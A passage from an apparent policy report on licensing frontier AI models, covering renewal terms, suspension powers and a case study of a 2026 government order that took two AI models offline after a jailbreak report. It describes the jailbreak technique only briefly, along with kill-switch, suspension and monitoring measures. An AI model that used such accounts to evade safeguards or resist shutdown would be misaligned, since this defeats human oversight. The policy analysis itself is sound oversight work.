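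Other proposals would require regular checks without making permission depend on them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act would have had private verifiers audit large developers every six months and whenever the director of CAISI asked. Anthropic proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, and more often if AI progress accelerates. Each report would assess the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss what had changed since the previous report. An independent evaluator would publish a review of each report. Developers would also certify to the government once a year that they had followed their own safety frameworks.

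The next table compares these reports with an expiring licence. It assumes a version of Anthropic's proposal in which the agency can act only on listed violations.

| Situation | Six-monthly reports | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer submits nothing | The agency can seek a fine or stop the developer's next models | Assistant A has to leave the market |
| The evidence shows a significant catastrophic risk | The agency can seek a remedy, and in extreme cases restrict Assistant A | The licensing body refuses renewal |
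| The reports are complete, but officials find them unconvincing | The agency cannot act | The licensing body can refuse renewal |

Six-monthly reports arrive twice as often as applications to renew a one-year licence, cover a developer's riskier internal models, and don't put customers at risk of suddenly losing service. But a weak report has few consequences for a system already on sale. A licensing law could combine these reports with licence renewal by requiring a report every six months and making every second one the core of the developer's renewal application.

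### The R-BED proposal

Srivastava's R-BED framework, published in November 2026, sets an expiry date for permission as well as for test results. It is meant for organisations deciding whether to keep using their own AI systems, but a licensing body could adapt it.

A licence would last no longer than the earliest expiry date of any evidence it depends on, and there would also be an overall maximum. The maximum would be 90 days if the possible harm is severe and either the safeguards are weak, the evidence is out of date, or staff might notice a failure too late. It would be 180 days if the possible harm is severe but the safeguards are verified and the evidence is current, and 365 days for most less severe cases. A system that could help with a major cyberattack would therefore never qualify for more than 180 days, so Assistant A's one-year licence would be too long under these defaults.

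A change to the system could end the life of a test result sooner, depending on the size of the change and how much the result relies on the part that changed:

| How much the result depends on the changed part | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | A person reviews it | Testers repeat it | It becomes invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | A person reviews it | Testers repeat it |
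| Slightly | No effect | No effect | A person reviews it |

If a test needed repeating, the old result could support the existing permission until a fixed deadline, but could not support expanding what the system may do. Srivastava illustrates the rules with an invented customer-service agent that pays refunds. A major change to its model invalidates one of four test results, requires retesting for a second and review of a third, and does not affect the fourth.

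R-BED is an untested proposal. Srivastava describes the periods as illustrative defaults without data behind them, and does not know whether the framework is affordable to run. The rules also do not account for the cumulative effect of very small changes. If Assistant A's twelve monthly updates all counted as very small, a moderately dependent result would stay valid until its expiry date. A developer that could choose how long its evidence stayed valid would choose a long period, so in a licensing scheme the authority would have to set the maximum.

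### Choosing the term

AI is developing quickly, which is a reason to keep licence terms short. METR's November study found that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year (2<sup>12/3.6</sup>) and ten-thousandfold in four. If the best models now complete ten-hour tasks, they would complete 100-hour tasks in a year and 100,000-hour tasks, or about 50 years of full-time work, in four. Nobody has tests for tasks that long, so the four-year figure is only an extrapolation.

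This growth happens because developers release new models. A version of Assistant A with fixed weights, tools and filters would complete the same tasks after four years as on its first day, but its surroundings would change. Attackers could use a newer model to find ways round Assistant A's filters, or to finish parts of an attack that Assistant A cannot do. But attackers with access to a much better model may have little use for Assistant A, and defenders can use the new models too. A tenfold increase in task length is therefore a reason to doubt that year-old assumptions about attackers and defenders still hold, but it doesn't mean Assistant A is ten times as dangerous.

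A simple calculation can help to set the term. Let *T* be the term in years, *C* the cost of one renewal, *f* the number of new faults a year that only renewal would find, and *H* the harm that each fault causes per year. If faults appear at random times and renewal finds all of them, each lasts *T*/2 years on average. The total yearly cost is

*C*/*T* + *fHT*/2

and it is lowest when *T* = √(2*C*/*fH*). Suppose a renewal costs the developer and the licensing body $2 million together, such a fault appears once every five years, and it causes $20 million of harm a year. The best term is then exactly one year. The table gives the results for other terms, along with the number of renewals if 30 systems hold licences.

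| Term | Growth in task length at the frontier | Renewals a year for 30 systems | Yearly cost per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 120 | $8.5 million |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 60 | $5 million |
| 1 year | 10 times | 30 | $4 million |
| 2 years | 100 times | 15 | $5 million |
| 4 years | 10,000 times | 7.5 | $8.5 million |

The inputs are guesses, but the result is not very sensitive to them. A term of six months or two years costs only a quarter more than the best one. Because the formula takes a square root, the best term would halve only if a fault were four times as harmful. The calculation is much less useful for catastrophes, because nobody can estimate their probability and cost well.

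One year is a reasonable starting point for a frontier system. A system with a new and dangerous ability could get six months at first, because the authority will learn most in that period. Renewal every two years may be enough for a system that rarely changes and is less capable than many others on sale. A four-year term, which the EU allows for some certificates, would suit a narrow tool such as a face scanner better than it would suit Assistant A.

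The first licences should also expire on different dates. If 12 systems received one-year licences on the day the law took effect, all 12 would need renewal at once. At 15 days each, the reviews would keep three teams busy for 60 days. Giving the first licences terms of seven to 18 months would spread out the work.

### The renewal file for Assistant A

Suppose Assistant A's licence runs from 1 January to 31 December 2027. A workable timetable would be:

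1. By 2 September, 120 days before expiry, the developer submits its renewal file.
2. Within ten days, the licensing body tells the developer whether anything is missing.
3. During September and October, officials and an independent evaluator check the file and repeat some of the tests.
4. By 1 November, the licensing body sends the developer its provisional findings, and the developer has two weeks to answer them.
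5. By 1 December, the licensing body publishes its decision, which gives customers at least 30 days' notice if the answer is no.

The file describes the version in use in September, but three or four monthly updates will follow before the new licence begins. The developer should keep submitting test results for each one. It should also avoid replacing the underlying model during the review unless it is willing to start again.

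The developer should be able to reuse evidence that is still valid. The table shows how this might apply to each part of the file.

| Part of the file | What the developer submits | What it can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Version and changes | Hashes, current instructions and filters, and every change since the baseline | The change records kept during the year |
| Safeguard tests | Results for the current version and a saved copy of the baseline, including new kinds of attack | The baseline's answers to the old requests |
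| Hacking tests | New results with current tools and the best known methods of elicitation | The old tasks, if they are still hard enough |
| Biology trial | The original trial and new, cheaper tests of biology skills | The trial, if the new tests show no important gain |
| Use and incidents | Totals for conversations, harmful answers, serious incidents and near misses | The routine monitoring reports |
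| Argument for acceptable risk | An updated argument with every change marked | Any claim whose evidence still applies |

Reusing the biology trial saves the most time, but an old trial can be misleading even if Assistant A's biology skills have not improved. Participants who had never used an AI model in 2026 might be much better at using one a year later. The developer could check this with a small group of new participants before relying on the old result.

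The hacking tests are the hardest to reuse because testers may have found better ways to elicit the model's abilities, even if its weights stayed the same. If the saved baseline scores higher on retesting, the original evaluation underestimated its abilities. The licensing body should then treat the higher score as the true starting point, but should not raise the limit to match.

Marking the changes in the argument makes the review quicker, but officials may then read only the marked parts. One reviewer should therefore start from the full argument without seeing last year's decision. That would also make it harder to copy the developer's reasoning into the official report, as the NRC's staff sometimes did.

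The licensing body can grant a shorter or conditional renewal instead of a full renewal or a refusal. It could renew for six months because one test was inconclusive, or renew on the condition that the developer switch off a tool. For the version in the earlier example that failed the new split-request attack, the sensible decision in November would be to renew only if a new filter brought the rate below 3% before 31 December.

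### When the renewal decision is late

EU pesticide law shows how extensions can become routine. A manufacturer has to apply for renewal three years before an ingredient's approval ends. If the review runs late for reasons beyond the manufacturer's control, the European Commission extends the approval. The fungicide boscalid's approval was due to expire in July 2018, but repeated extensions kept it on the market for more than another seven years.

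In November 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in cases on the fungicides boscalid and dimoxystrobin and the weedkiller glyphosate, holding that it could not grant extensions automatically. The Commission has to check whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay and choose a length that fits the case. In December the Commission instead proposed ending periodic renewal for most pesticide ingredients and reviewing particular ones when there was a reason. A licensing body that cannot keep up with renewals may face similar pressure to abandon them.

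American nuclear law automatically extends a reactor's licence if the owner applies for renewal at least five years before it ends. The licence then continues until the NRC makes a final decision. The owner of Indian Point 2, near New York City, applied in 2007. The licence was due to end in September 2013, but the NRC did not renew it until 2018, so the reactor ran for five years past its original expiry date. Inspections and the other safety rules still applied, which made the delay less dangerous than it sounds. For an AI system with a one-year licence, a delay of that length would cover five renewals.

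A similar rule would probably apply to AI licences in the United States even if Congress never mentioned it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while a renewal application is pending, if the holder submitted a complete application on time. For an AI licence to end on its expiry date regardless, Congress would have to provide for that expressly in the law.

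The table compares three possible rules for a decision that comes four months late. It assumes that all of the developer's $600 million in annual revenue comes from Assistant A.

| Rule | The licensing body causes the delay | The developer causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| The licence lapses | Users lose a system that may be safe, and the developer loses $200 million in sales | The developer loses $200 million in sales |
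| The licence continues automatically | Users keep the system | The developer keeps $200 million in sales, even if it expects a refusal |
| The licensing body can issue a 60-day provisional licence | Users keep the system for 60 days, and longer only if officials justify a second one | The developer gets no provisional licence, so the original one lapses |

If a renewal review is unfinished when the licence term ends, the licensing body can let the licence lapse, extend it automatically or grant a short provisional licence. Letting it lapse punishes the developer and its customers for the licensing body's mistakes. Utah's prescribing pilots work this way, but they involve far fewer people than a general-purpose assistant does. Automatic extension rewards a developer that delays. A short provisional licence is the best option because someone has to decide whether to grant it and explain why.

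The law should limit provisional licences so that they do not end up like the pesticide extensions. Assistant A could receive one only if its developer had submitted a complete file on time and the review had found no sign of a catastrophic risk. While the licence lasted, the developer could make only changes that reduced risk. A senior official would have to publish an explanation for a second 60-day licence, and there could be no third. If the licensing body had not decided after 120 days, a judge could order it to do so within a week. Officials would by then have had the file for about eight months, counting from the September application.

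## Suspending or withdrawing a licence

The licensing body needs the power to act on a dangerous fault before the licence expires, and it should be able to choose among several responses. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), describe enforcement as a pyramid that starts with persuasion and ends with the loss of a licence. A regulator that can only impose the most severe penalty will rarely use it, so companies can safely ignore its warnings.

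### From a warning to withdrawal

The table shows a possible series of steps for Assistant A.

| Step | What happens | Evidence the licensing body needs |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The developer investigates and replies within five days | One credible report or unusual test result |
| Correction order | The developer has 14 days to repair a filter | A repeat test that confirms the fault |
| Restriction | Only verified security firms can use the tool that runs programs | Evidence that links the fault to that tool or to certain users |
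| Return to an earlier version | The developer restores last month's version | Evidence that an update caused the fault and that the older version does not have it |
| Suspension | Nobody can use Assistant A for up to 30 days | Good reason to expect severe harm that smaller steps would not prevent |
| Permanent withdrawal | The licence ends, and the developer has to apply for a new one | Proof, after a hearing, that the developer cannot fix the fault or deceived the licensing body |

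The licensing body does not have to take these steps in order. Suppose someone reports a trick that makes Assistant A help with break-ins, and the worst result would be an attack within ten days that causes $1 billion of damage. A ten-day suspension would prevent the attack but cost the developer about $16 million in sales and its customers perhaps $34 million. Switching off the tool that runs programs would cost $2 million and remove 80% of the risk. If *p* is the chance of the attack, the expected costs in millions of dollars are 1,000*p* for doing nothing, 2 + 200*p* for switching off the tool and 50 for the suspension.

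The restriction is cheapest if *p* is between 0.25% and 24%, and the suspension is cheapest above 24%. A plausible report can therefore justify switching off one tool, but suspending the whole system needs much stronger evidence. The required certainty falls as the possible harm grows. If the attack could cause $100 billion of damage, suspension would be cheapest whenever *p* is above 0.24%.

Permanent withdrawal needs the strongest evidence, which officials can gather while a suspension protects the public. Withdrawal suits a developer that hid a material change better than one that made an honest mistake. It also has to cover close copies, or the developer could retrain the model slightly and sell it under a new name. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, an emergency order would extend to any model made by changing the banned model's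 weights, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The second rule is broad, because developers often use one model to write training data for the next. A withdrawal order should exempt a successor that passes the tests the old system failed.

The US Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it moves to suspend or revoke the licence. The agency can skip these steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public safety requires faster action.

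### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours, although it had no licensing law. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against this kind of use, while Mythos 5 had fewer.

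Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, to which Anthropic later added about 50. The administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other news reports named the South Korean company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

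Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

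On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Shortly after 5 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. Under export law, letting a foreign national in the United States use controlled technology can count as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

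An order that restricted some users therefore became a complete suspension. A licensing body that plans to restrict a system by nationality, age or profession should first require that the developer can identify those users.

Talks in Washington stalled the following week, but on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

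#### The evidence for the order

Officials believed that the jailbreak gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official says that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking adds that the company at first refused to treat Amazon's report as a real problem, but a source close to Anthropic denies this. The security argument for acting quickly is reasonable. A model with unusual hacking abilities had been public for only three days, and officials could not know whether the first jailbreak would lead to a much worse one, so waiting a month for certainty could have meant acting too late.

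Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the reported technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. The company says the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with older and weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could write one.

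Anthropic ran these comparisons on its own product, and the government has not published its evidence. But other companies' models were among those tested, so outsiders with the Amazon report could easily check the results. On the public evidence, the jailbreak justified a correction order and perhaps a temporary block on some coding requests, but it does not appear to have justified a worldwide shutdown. The concern about the Korean company was a better reason to limit who could use Mythos 5 than to withdraw Fable 5 from public use.

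The eventual remedy was close to a correction order. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

#### Criticism of the process

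Much of the criticism concerns how the government made its decision. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had told officials about the launch several times, and Axios quotes a source close to the company as saying the officials did not object. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release. If so, the administration reversed its decision within days without giving the company new written findings.

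In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that the order was issued without a systematic comparison with other models. He considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similar in capability and asks whether a phone call about it would have led to the same order. He also criticises the administration for lifting the controls without publicly explaining what had made the models acceptable, although Anthropic did describe its new filter.

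The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky" legal ground and relied on powers never designed for publicly available AI systems, particularly those that people use only through an API. No court ruled on its legality before the government lifted the controls.

### Emergency powers in Europe and the United States

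Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model and then ask its developer to comply with the law, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

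The table compares this power with those in two American proposals. The FRONTIER column describes the July text, and the SAFE column describes what the sponsors announced when they released an outline in November.

| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Bill | Outline of a planned bill |
| Reason for stopping a model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | An imminent catastrophic risk | A "serious and immediate danger" |
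| Chance to respond first | Usually at least ten working days, unless the case is urgent | Yes, unless the danger is too imminent | Sponsors promise due process |
| Length of an order | No fixed limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit in the sponsors' announcement |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $10 million a day for each violation, and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations | Civil penalties |

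The EU standard gives officials the most freedom. It could cover a fault that might cause $200 million of damage, which would usually fall below FRONTIER's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The SAFE wording comes from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, which calls the power "targeted" but does not explain how a developer could appeal. FRONTIER's daily penalty would be about six times daily sales for Assistant A's developer, but only about 7% of daily sales for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, so the threat of prison might matter more to the larger company. The EU's maximum penalty equals about 11 days of worldwide sales for any developer large enough for the 3% to apply.

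FRONTIER has the most detailed procedure. The Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that the evidence was adequate. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would require written findings and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but only on new findings based on the latest facts.

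The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, also describes a requirement for private evaluators (IVOs) to refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if they conclude that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give officials a trained evaluator's findings to act on, whereas the Fable order followed calls from companies.

Stan reports that the draft from Senate negotiators would let companies go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model, but that in September the senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence before ordering emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber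 incident* (2026).

### Safeguards against misuse

FRONTIER's hearing would come too late to help in a short dispute. A developer that asked for one on the tenth day might wait until the fortieth for a decision, and it could not go to court before the final order unless it claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end before a judge considered the evidence. A 45-day suspension would cost Assistant A's developer about $74 million in sales. A court could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and the order would stay in force during the case unless the judge paused it.

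A licensing law could let officials suspend a system immediately but require a judge to review the case within seven days. At that stage the judge would decide only whether the evidence was strong enough to keep the system off the market for a few more weeks. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless the judge extended it. Some evidence might be classified, so the judge would need the power to read it in private and give the developer a summary.

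Written reasons are useful even if nobody goes to court. FRONTIER would require each order to describe the danger, any possible fix by the developer, and when the restriction would end. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and explain publicly why an order had ended early, which would answer Sexton's complaint about the lifting of the Fable controls. But the public might never see a provisional order that lapsed.

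Listed grounds for action also need a measure of severity. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic and several partners began work on a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A licensing body should not simply add up the four scores, because a high score for ease of use could then offset a low score for added ability. By Anthropic's account, the Fable technique was easy to use but gave attackers almost nothing new. The companies have an interest in a scale that understates their own faults, so the licensing body should set the level that triggers each sanction.

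To treat developers equally, the licensing body should test similar systems for the same fault before it suspends one system's licence. Suppose a new trick gets Assistant A to write working attack code in 60 of 100 attempts. Within two days, officials could try the trick 100 times on each of three similar licensed systems. If two of them also produced the code about 60 times, suspending only Assistant A would send attackers to those two, so the licensing body should give the same order to the developers of all three vulnerable systems. If each of the rivals produced the code five times or fewer, the licensing body would have a good reason to treat Assistant A differently.

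Officials may also try to avoid the safeguards by using another law. FRONTIER would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still use export controls and give a different reason, such as keeping a technology from a rival country. To prevent this, the Center for American Progress proposes safeguards that would apply whichever law the government used.

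### Customers and replacements

Many companies have connected AI models to their own software, so a suspension can interrupt work that has nothing to do with the fault. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for indirect connections, including tools that switch automatically to the newest model. It added that a company might have to check its contracts, data rules and testing requirements before moving to another model. A hospital that uses Assistant A to summarise patient records could not safely do all this in 90 minutes.

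The licence could require Assistant A's developer to keep an earlier approved version ready, and large customers could practise switching to it twice a year. This would help after a bad update, but not if both versions had the same fault. A hospital should therefore also have a way to work without Assistant A, either with another supplier or on paper. The developer also needs to practise shutting Assistant A down. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that a shutdown power is of little use if nobody has tested the procedure.

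Suspending a system can also increase harm if its users move to something worse. Suppose people send Assistant A 10,000 harmful requests a month, and a bad update has raised its failure rate to 4%, so it gives 400 harmful answers. After a suspension, 6,000 of the requests go to a rival with a 2% failure rate, 2,000 go to an open-weight model that answers half of them, and the rest stop. The total rises to 1,120 harmful answers. Restoring an earlier version of Assistant A with a 2% failure rate would result in 200. The result would be different if Assistant A had a dangerous ability that no other available system had, because attackers could not get that ability elsewhere.

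Suspending a licence also cuts off defenders. The June order stopped security teams from using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software, and the American organisations among them waited two weeks or more to get it back, while attackers could still use other tools. A licensing body should consider letting trusted defenders keep using a suspended system, unless the system is acting dangerously or thieves may have access to it.

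### Foreign services and open weights

A licensing body can order a foreign developer to stop serving people in its country, but it may need the developer's cooperation to enforce the order. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

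The same authority had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025. The companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone could already download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model. A licensing body could also order local cloud companies and payment services to stop dealing with an unlicensed developer. These measures would keep a system away from most ordinary users and businesses, but a determined attacker could get round them.

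Open weights are even harder to control. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them obey an order to delete it, 100 copies remain, and any of their owners can publish it again. FRONTIER's orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. They would probably not cover a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. An order could still remove the model from the main download sites, stop commercial hosts from offering it, and warn defenders about what it can do.

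A licensing body has much more control if the developer at first offers the model only as a hosted service. For Assistant A, it could require six months of hosted use before considering an application to publish the weights. During that time it could suspend the service if something went wrong, and evaluators could test a copy with the safeguards removed. FRONTIER would treat releasing an existing model's weights as a substantial modification if the release called for a new risk assessment, and the developer would then have to publish a new report. That requirement is too weak for a model that could help cause a catastrophe without its safeguards. The licence for such a model should prohibit publishing the weights.
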